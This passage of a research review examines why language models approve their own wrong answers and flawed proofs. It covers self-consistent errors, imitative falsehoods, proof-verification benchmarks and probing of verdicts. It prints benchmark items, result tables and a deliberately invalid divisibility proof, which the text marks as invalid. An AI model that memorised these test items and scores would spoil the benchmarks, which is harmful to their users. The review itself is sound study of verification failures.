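| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

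Semantic entropy is the better detector of inconsistent errors in every row, and close to useless for self-consistent ones. The definition makes this almost inevitable. If every wrong answer in the comparison comes with perfect agreement, no right answer can score better, and the most it can do is tie. Let u be the share of right answers that also come with perfect agreement. Those right answers tie with every wrong one and the rest lose, so AUROC is u/2, which cannot exceed 0.5. (The figures of 0.52 and 0.54 may reflect details of the estimate. It used ten samples, while the classification of errors used 15.)

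P(True) also does worse on self-consistent errors in every row, but it stays above 0.5, so judging a finished answer uses some information that repetition misses. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' view that reading an answer is a different computation from producing it. The amount of extra information varies a great deal. On SciQ, P(True) barely separated Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors from its right answers, and it did worse than with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

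AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it gives no acceptance rate by itself. Under the bell-curve model, however, it determines the sensitivity d′ through

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For Llama on SciQ, d′ comes to 1.01 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. With a cut-off that accepted 90% of its right answers, the model would accept about 61% of its inconsistent errors and about 80% of its self-consistent errors.

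These figures also help to explain why stronger models might approve more of their own mistakes, as Lu and colleagues found. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones per 100 questions, and a large model makes 10 of each. If both accepted errors at the rates just calculated, overall false acceptance would be 65% for the small model and 70% for the large one, only because a larger share of the large model's errors are self-consistent. This effect is modest, so a large rise would need another cause as well.

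Using a model's internal states helps detect its errors, but self-consistent errors are still harder to distinguish from correct answers than inconsistent ones. A classifier trained on Llama's internal states scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors in SciQ and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

Tan and colleagues mention two possible reasons why models settle on these errors: biases from supervised training, and misconceptions common in the text the models learned from. They did not establish the cause.

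### Falsehoods that people repeat

A language model learns to predict what people write, and people write many things that are false. Lin, Hilton and Evans used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. A model that predicts the text well will tend to give such answers. In 2021 they published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on 38 topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. It can't, but advice to try it has circulated widely.

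The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers also made control questions by changing a few words so that no popular falsehood applied. Larger models did better on these, as they usually do on other tasks, which suggests that the falsehoods, rather than the style of question, lowered their scores on the original questions.

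That pattern did not last. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that further training on human feedback brought large improvements. The training text usually contains debunkings as well as myths, and training after the prediction stage can make a model more likely to give the debunking.

TruthfulQA is now a poor guide to how often current models repeat misconceptions. Its questions have been public for five years, so models may have seen them, with the answers, in training. Lin and colleagues also chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and other models may get different questions wrong. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that, in the original multiple-choice version, a few simple rules about the wording of the options could pick the right answer nearly 80% of the time without using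 the question.

Comparing results within one model is more useful for understanding self-verification. In Phalod's tests, a small Qwen model was much worse at judging its own answers on common misconceptions than on school science. When a false belief is common in the training text, an answer that repeats it resembles many sentences the model has learned to predict. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap in performance doesn't isolate the effect of misconceptions.

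Full Fact's more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested how chatbots answer questions where misinformation is common. Fact checkers at the British charity put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. On some of the more sensitive questions, none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation.

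The chatbots' errors were less notorious. They sometimes gave outdated information, such as an old policy or figure, as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Like a myth, an outdated fact has a large body of text supporting it, and that text was once correct. A model that checks such an answer from memory will find plenty of support for it, and cannot detect changes made after its training.

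Neither TruthfulQA nor the Full Fact benchmark has a model review an answer it gave earlier. A chatbot that avoids a myth in reply to an open question might still approve the myth when it appears as a finished answer. It might also reject a myth it had just repeated. Twenty-two questions are too few to show how common either problem is, even with many repetitions.

### Private inventions and shared falsehoods

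ChatGPT invented the case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The coughing advice is also false, but it appears in thousands of texts written by people, so it is probably in the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web.

When a model checks its own answers, it may not matter much whether an error is a common misconception or something the model made up. If the model tends to give the same answer each time, it can accept either error just as readily. Another model has its own gaps and tendencies, so it may have no particular reason to accept the made-up claim.

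Two results support this for factual errors in general. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The Llama model is much larger, which probably explains part of the gap. But Simhi and colleagues found little overlap even between models of similar size. They took questions that both models in a pair could answer and looked at the errors that the changed prompts produced. Both models were wrong on only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one of them now got wrong.

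A low overlap in answers creates a chance that the second model will disagree with the first one's error, a chance that the first model does not have when checking alone. It does not guarantee that the second model will reject the error, because a model is more likely to find a mistake plausible when reading it than to make the same mistake unprompted. A lenient verifier may accept a false case name simply because it looks like a case name.

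That chance is smaller for a popular falsehood. Two models from different companies may have learned the same myth from the same web pages, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Neither study separated misconceptions from other errors, so it is unknown how much more often models share them. The 9.6% figure is consistent with a small group of errors being widely shared and the large majority being unique to one model.

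### How often current models guess

The models in *HACK* and *Too Consistent to Detect* are small and, by late 2026, old. AA-Omniscience is a regularly updated source for leading models. It tests them on factual questions and lets them answer that they do not know. The company that runs it, Artificial Analysis (2026), revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and questions it had published. This avoids some of the problems with TruthfulQA.

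Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

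Higher accuracy does not by itself make a model less likely to guess. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test but guessed more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but also had a higher hallucination rate.

This rate measures guessing, and the model never reviews its answer. A model that guesses freely might still reject many of its guesses if asked about them afterwards. The rate also combines the kinds of error that *HACK* separates, since a wrong answer counts the same whether the model was choosing at random among five names or was sure of one.

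The guessing rate affects how many errors a verifier has to catch. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon fails to answer 42 correctly. It gives wrong answers to 11% of those 42 and leaves the rest unanswered, so about 5 of its answers are wrong, or 7% of all the answers it gives. A model with the same knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong answers, or 30% of its total. If a verifier then accepted 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted answers would be false for Gemini 4 Carbon and 22% for the model with the higher guessing rate.

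## Why do nearly correct solutions and proofs pass?

Unlike a wrong name or date, a nearly correct solution is mostly sound. A verifier that reads it line by line will rightly agree with almost all of it, and may miss the error or gap that makes it invalid. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematician who worked with an AI system writes that a subtly wrong argument from the system "looks exactly like one that is right".

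### A proof with one invalid step

Here is a short proof that the product of any four consecutive positive whole numbers is a multiple of 24.

1. Among four consecutive numbers, at least one is a multiple of 2, at least one is a multiple of 3, and one is a multiple of 4.
2. So the product is a multiple of 2, of 3 and of 4.
3. Since 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the product is a multiple of 24.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because 12 is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4 but not of 24. Every multiple of 4 is already a multiple of 2, so the proof counts the same factor twice.

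A verifier could check this proof carefully and still approve it. Steps 1 and 2 are true, and the multiplication in step 3 is correct. The conclusion is also true, so examples confirm it: 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is 24, and 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 is 1,680, which is 70 × 24. To find the error, the verifier has to check whether every number divisible by 2, 3 and 4 is also divisible by 24, including numbers that aren't products of consecutive numbers.

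The proof is easy to fix. Two of the four numbers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8 as well as of 3. A verifier that can supply this argument may do so while reading step 3 and not notice that it is missing from the proof.

### Why longer proofs are harder to check

A verifier can reject a proof after finding one fatal flaw. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* points out that to accept a proof, the verifier has to confirm that it covers every case, meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, and supports its conclusion. A verifier that accepts whenever nothing looks wrong has not confirmed these things.

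Length matters even if the verifier examines every step equally well. Suppose it gives each step a score for how suspicious it looks, with invalid steps scoring well above valid ones on average (d′ = 3), and rejects the proof if any step scores above a cut-off. Each sound step is another chance to raise a mistaken objection, so longer proofs need a higher cut-off. To accept 90% of valid five-step proofs, the verifier can object to 2.1% of sound steps, and it will then accept 15% of proofs with one invalid step. For 40-step proofs it can object to only 0.26% of sound steps, and it will accept 38% of those with one invalid step. (This assumes that the scores of different steps are independent.)

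A long proof also requires the verifier to keep track of exactly what earlier steps established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a nonzero number d and its negative, −d. A later step treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but not the later claim. The step looks fine unless the verifier rereads the exact wording of the early result.

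### How often models accept flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, one of them at two settings, as verifiers of 888 model-written proofs. The models had no reference solution. The problems came from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts read each proof as a whole and marked fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

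| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | d′ | Rejection score when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4% | 26.2% | 1.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 26.7% | 1.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 1.3 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 1.4 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 0.8 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 1.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 1.5 | 43.0 |
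| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.5 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.4 | 32.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.4 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.5 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, while GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) rejected 73.3%. But Claude accepted nearly all of the valid proofs, while GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected about a fifth of them. We can measure how well each model distinguishes valid from invalid proofs by calculating d′ from its two acceptance rates, and the two models' values are almost the same. Every model except GPT-5.2 has a d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, so most of the variation in false acceptance comes from how lenient the models are. GPT-5.5-xhigh was often too strict. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the paper's error analysis, it treated something harmless, such as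 a conventional omission, as a real error.

False acceptance would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of proofs. The researchers had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those that got mixed verdicts, which removed the obvious cases. The labelling rules count a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors, even recoverable ones, so some of the accepted "invalid" proofs may have needed only a small correction. The proofs came from a range of models, so these figures mostly measure how models judge each other's work.

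One proof in the set has its fatal error in the last step. The task was to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. Apart from a fixable sign error, the proof correctly shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle. It then concludes that the circle is the shortest, without establishing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number N above 1 is smaller than N² and so can't be the largest.

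### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

A verifier can reject an invalid proof by objecting to a step that is correct. If the generator revises the proof based on that objection, it will rework the correct step and leave the error in place.

Kong and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, shown in the last column of the table. Another model compared each verdict with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. Accepting an invalid proof scored 0. Rejecting it scored 0.5 if the reasons were weak or wrong, 0.75 if the verdict identified the fatal error but missed or added lesser ones, and full credit if it identified the errors that mattered.

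The stricter score was on average 12.3 points lower than the plain rejection rate. GPT-5.5-xhigh dropped from 73.3 to 55.1, which is about 0.75 credits per rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 37.9 to 35.0, or 0.92 credits per rejection, so it objected less often but usually for good reason. A model that rejects a fifth of valid proofs over trivialities will also reject some invalid proofs over trivialities, without finding the real error.

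Kong and colleagues also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on the experts' annotations and had it check each proof eight times, accepting a proof only if all eight checks did. On 94 proofs kept out of the training, requiring eight acceptances lowered the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the checks had been independent, all eight would have accepted only 19% of the valid proofs, so they must usually have agreed. The original model accepted 48.4% of the invalid proofs, so most of the improvement came from the training.

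On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 20.0% of the invalid ones and 63.2% of the valid ones. The trained verifier accepted fewer of the invalid proofs and more of the valid ones, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers' prompt gives a reference solution only to that system.

### Errors a model avoids but does not catch

Kong and colleagues compared the errors in GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs with those in the invalid proofs it accepted. This comparison can help show whether a model catches the kinds of errors it rarely makes.

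| Type of error | In its 94 failed proofs | In the 112 invalid proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (misreads the problem or aims at the wrong result) | 41 | 11 |
| Assumption (adds a condition or misuses a theorem) | 12 | 1 |
| Reasoning (makes an unjustified leap or a false claim) | 26 | 74 |
| Structure (leaves the argument incomplete or misreferences a step) | 2 | 25 |
| Other | 13 | 1 |

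GPT-5.5 made only two structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked 25 when checking proofs. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that can avoid an error when writing a proof can't necessarily detect it in someone else's. These counts don't show how well GPT-5.5 detects each type of error, because the number it overlooked also depends on how many errors of each type the 888 proofs contained. Weaker models leave more arguments incomplete. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, for example, made 18 structural errors in 177 failed proofs.

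Better provers tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs. On 31 advanced problems that appeared in both the proving and the checking tests, the models' proving scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their stricter rejection scores. The correlation with accepting valid proofs was −0.49, so better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers accept fewer wrong answers from other model families, but it does not show how models treat their own proofs.

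### Repeating the error or repairing it

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) looks at what verifiers write when they approve a flawed proof. The researchers tested six models on model-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs. The paper uses "false negative" for accepting a flawed proof and "false positive" for rejecting a valid one, the reverse of the usual terms in work on self-verification.

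Verifiers commonly pass flawed proofs in two ways. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed step and declares it valid, as gpt-oss-120b did when it approved a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. Other times it supplies an argument that the proof lacks, then approves the proof as if it had included that argument. For example, suppose a proof says that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24 because it is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4. A verifier could make the first mistake by writing that any multiple of 2, 3 and 4 must be a multiple of 24. It could make the second by explaining that the product is a multiple of 8 and of 3, which is true but not in the proof.

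Naik and colleagues developed one prompt that uses the habit of repairing proofs. It asks the model what would have to change to make the proof correct, and tells it to reject the proof if anything would. With this and 11 other prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 errors at least once, but with the strictest single prompt it found only 108. The model could therefore recognise most of the errors when a prompt directed its attention to them. However, the prompts were tuned on the same 140 proofs, and some led the model to reject many valid proofs.

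A grader can also notice a gap but underestimate how serious it is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that ProofGrader, an automated grader that awards partial marks, sometimes treated a false general claim as a missing justification, even though the whole method depended on it. ProofGrader also gave credit for polished structure and technical vocabulary without checking that the key conditions held. In one solution, Gemini built an elaborate argument that required certain paths not to cross, but never verified that they didn't.

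Some tests find low rates of false acceptance. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded competition proofs, Naik and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.2 accepted 35% of flawed proofs. AdvancedMathBench covers more advanced mathematics and deliberately includes proofs that are hard to judge, and the two tests also used different prompts.

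The prompt can greatly affect how often a model accepts incorrect proofs. In tests by Naik and colleagues, a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject many correct proofs. This prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

### Research proofs that mathematicians refereed

Research mathematics often has no answer key, so only experts can judge whether a proof is right. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose problems from their own research to AI systems. Four systems submitted solutions in the second round, and two or three mathematicians refereed each solution.

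Barkallah and colleagues turned some of these reports into a test called FirstProofGradingBench. They left out one system whose proofs had many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 needed major revisions and three were essentially flawless. The flawed proofs contained 24 errors. One flawed proof, on a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), asserted without any calculation or argument that a crucial relation reverses in the required way.

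GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one pass when it read each proof as a whole, and repeated passes added almost nothing. About three quarters of its objections matched an error that the referees had reported. The 46% of errors it missed is not a false acceptance rate, because a verifier that misses one fatal error in a proof can still reject the proof for another.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 rewrite each proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each block separately. It found 66% of the errors in one pass and up to 71% with repeated passes. In the Olympiad example, this method put the exact wording of the early result next to the step that misused it, and the verifier caught the mistake.

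Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a more demanding way of checking individual steps. For each step, an AI agent must write a detailed derivation that lists the earlier results it uses, the outside theorems it relies on and their sources, and the routine facts it assumes. The agent accepts the proof only if it can justify every step. A step it cannot expand stays open, and if the agent stops making progress, it rejects the proof.

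Sun used 21 proofs from the first round of First Proof, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and ran each method three times. A verifier counted as catching an invalid proof only if it also pointed to a step that was wrong.

| Method | Invalid proofs missed (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
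| Codex 5.4, detailed derivation of each step | 0 | 3 |

Sun attributes the missed errors to "context poisoning", in which plausible statements hide a flaw. One invalid proof repeatedly passed all three simpler checks. The detailed method caught it, but also rejected three valid proofs that relied on conventions the agent did not recognize. Two of those proofs divided by numbers that specialists assume to be positive, although the formal definition allows zero.

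The sample is too small to rank the methods. Checking sentence by sentence and the detailed method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly with a simple request to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, but Sun suspects that its training may have included public discussions of the First Proof problems. These proofs, like those in FirstProofGradingBench, came mostly from systems other than the verifier.

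### When a system checks its own research proofs

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent, built on Gemini Deep Think, that writes, checks and revises proofs. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 solutions. Mathematicians gave a clear grade to 200 of these and found that 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.

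The other 63 solutions were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős intended. The remaining 50 answered a different version of it, often a trivial one. Checking only the reasoning cannot catch this failure, because a proof can be valid and still answer the wrong question.

Of the solutions Aletheia accepted, 68.5% were wrong, but it may have accepted a much smaller share of the wrong solutions it produced. If it found no correct solution to any of the 488 problems where it accepted nothing, it accepted a wrong solution on 137 of the 625 problems it failed to solve, or 22%. The rate per draft could be even lower, since the agent can reject and revise several drafts before accepting one. Most accepted solutions were wrong because so few of the problems had a correct solution to accept.

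The same thing can happen when a model checks another model's work. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS had written for two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them.

Revision may also make flawed proofs harder to catch. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes cases in which a model rewrote a proof in response to its own criticism until it almost fully accepted a deeply flawed version. The paper hypothesizes that the revisions removed only the problems the model could detect.

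Experts sometimes disagree about whether a gap in a proof counts as an error. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős problem 1051. Four considered it correct, but one rejected it because it relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling out the argument. They still disagreed after discussing it.

A newer system did much better with its own proofs. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to both generate and verify proofs for research problems. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. The paper reports this as a false positive rate of zero, but the figure is actually the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. With only 17 accepted proofs, the true share could plausibly be as high as 16%.

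QED's verifier works in a fresh context. It compares the problem statement word for word, checks every citation, and then examines the reasoning step by step. In the developers' earliest attempts, the same model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even though those attempts already used separate calls. The more thorough procedure may explain the improvement, but QED also used a newer model than Aletheia and different problems.

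Studies comparing how models judge their own proofs and those of other models give mixed results. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) tested models as judges of proofs about Rust programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for proofs from its own model family, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 7.7 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were stricter with their own families, and GPT-5.2 accepted no incorrect proofs from either group. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini did about equally well on both. Unlike Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, these comparisons do not control for how hard each model's errors are to spot.

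Much more capable models still overlook errors in proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a system Liu's group works on, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In OSVerify, one agent flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real.

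In another of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. These cases were selected, so they do not give an error rate.

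## Why does a model miss the errors it makes?

A wrong answer can pass the model's own check for several reasons. The model may never have learned the right answer, or may have learned a false one, so the check has the same gap that produced the error. The answer may look right no matter who wrote it. The model may also miss an error because it appears in the model's own earlier text, even though it could detect the same error elsewhere. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same mistake, but they need different remedies. Experiments can separate them by changing what the model has learned, how plausible the wrong answer is, or where in the conversation it appears.

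### Missing facts and false beliefs

If a model guesses an obscure person's birthday because the date isn't in its memory, asking it to check the date won't supply it. Jin and colleagues' medical models fit this account, since they repeated most of their errors when they solved the questions again without seeing their first answers. A verifier that first writes its own solution has a similar problem, because it may repeat the mistake and then approve the answer because the two solutions match.

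A model can also miss an error because it checks its answer with the same faulty procedure that produced it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Language models typically read such a word in chunks like "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. A model that recounts the same way will probably repeat the error, but it can catch the mistake by spelling the word out.

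### A theorem about wrong answers and wrong verdicts

Kalai and colleagues also proved that a model's error rate in generating responses is at least about twice its error rate in classifying them as valid or invalid. The theorem applies to base models and assumes that the training text contains only valid responses. In full,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ.

- err is the probability that the model generates a wrong response.
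- err_iiv is the error rate of an "is it valid?" classifier. Half of its test items are responses from the training distribution, and half are plausible wrong responses picked uniformly at random. It labels a response valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/K.
- K is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses to any prompt, and k is the largest number of valid ones.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of responses above the cut-off. The model's responses fall in A with probability p̂(A), and those in the training distribution with probability p(A).

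The correction terms, k/K and δ, can both be small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so k/K is about 0.5%. The term δ measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to responses above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

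The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately, starting with accepting a wrong response. Each wrong response above the cut-off adds at most 1/(2K) to err_iiv for its prompt, because wrong responses make up half the test and there are at least K of them. The model generates that response with probability above 1/K, at least twice that amount.

The second kind is rejecting a valid response. If a fraction b of the training distribution falls at or below the cut-off, these rejections add b/2 to err_iiv. The model must also put at least b − δ of its probability there. Valid responses can account for at most k/K of that, since each prompt has at most k of them and each has probability at most 1/K. The rest, at least b − δ − k/K, must be on wrong responses. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

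This classifier applies a cut-off to the probabilities that the model uses to generate text, whereas self-verification prompts the model to read an answer and judge it. The errors in the classifier's test are also random, while a model checking its own work has to detect the errors it tends to make.

Two made-up models show how much this matters. Both must name a birthday, "I don't know" is not an option, and δ is zero.

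- One has no information and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date falls just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and gets half of its test wrong. The theorem then puts the model's error rate at 99.7% or more, which is almost exactly right. But the classifier accepts none of the model's wrong answers.
- The other has a false belief. It gives a particular wrong date 80% of the time and the right date 20% of the time, and both are above the cut-off. The classifier gets only 0.14% of its test wrong, because a random wrong date is rarely the one the model favours. Yet it accepts every wrong answer the model gives.

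The theorem therefore puts no limit on the false acceptance rate in self-verification. It also covers only base models, and later training can make calibration worse.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in the model can depend on which date is right. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share seen once is an estimate of the share never seen. The same argument applies when a model is prompted to check a birthday it has never seen. Its verdict can't depend on which date is right, so on average it will accept right and wrong dates equally often.

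Not knowing a fact explains why a model can't tell correct answers from false ones, but not why it accepts its false answers. A model that rejected every answer about an obscure person's birthday would be just as bad at telling correct answers from false ones.

### Wrong answers that look right

Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of plausibility by having Gemma 3 27B judge wrong answers it had not written. For each of 1,929 trivia questions, GPT-4o supplied a hard wrong answer (plausible and of the right kind), an easy one (on the right topic but clearly wrong) and one from an unrelated subject. The prompt called each of these "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". Gemma also judged its own answers to the same questions.

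| Source of the wrong answer | Accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| GPT-4o, hard | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4o, easy | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4o, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Knowledge alone can't explain these rates. Gemma had answered about three quarters of a larger set of questions correctly. If it did equally well on these questions, it didn't know the right answer to about a quarter of them. It accepted 31% of the hard wrong answers, so it must have accepted some on questions it could answer. It also rejected 89% of the easy wrong answers, which must include many on questions it couldn't answer, so a model can often reject an implausible answer without knowing the right one.

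A single fixed cut-off on plausibility could produce most of the pattern in the last column, where Gemma seems to become less lenient as the answers become less plausible. Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so its cut-off may hardly have moved. The measure c measures the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the average right answer and the average wrong one. Less plausible wrong answers lower that midpoint, so the same cut-off looks stricter. One passage in the paper instead attributes the pattern to the difficulty of the judgment, while a figure caption describes the lean towards yes as specific to the model's own answers.

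The 28-point gap between Gemma's own errors and the hard wrong answers is also an imperfect measure of favouritism, because Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the hard wrong answers cover every question, including the many it got right. Jin and colleagues controlled for this difference and still found an own-error effect in all six of their models. Plausibility may account for some of that effect too, since an error plausible enough for one model to produce may be less plausible to another.

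### A verdict that forms before the question

The probability with which Gemma generated a wrong answer barely predicted whether it would accept that answer, with an AUROC of 0.53. If acceptance depends on plausibility, this obvious measure of plausibility is nearly useless for Gemma. The confidence Gemma stated when it first answered was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.70, and the two combined reached 0.715.

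Kumaran and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the verdict. The probe used the activations at the line break directly after the answer in the checking prompt. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so at that point it has read the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.958 on the wrong answers. A similar probe on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.917, compared with 0.646 for that model's outward signals.

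To test whether these activations affect the verdict, the researchers scrambled the representation of the answer, which reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone raised d′ back to 0.89. Removing the information at the line break had no effect when the rest was intact, so the model must also hold the same evaluation elsewhere, probably at the last piece of the answer.

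Gemma's verdict on an answer seems to be largely settled by the time it reads the request to check it. The probe predicts this verdict, not whether the answer is correct, so its accuracy also suggests that when Gemma accepted a wrong answer, its internal evaluation had generally favoured that answer already, rather than detecting the error and approving it anyway. Gemma gave these verdicts as single letters, and a verifier that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to change its verdict.

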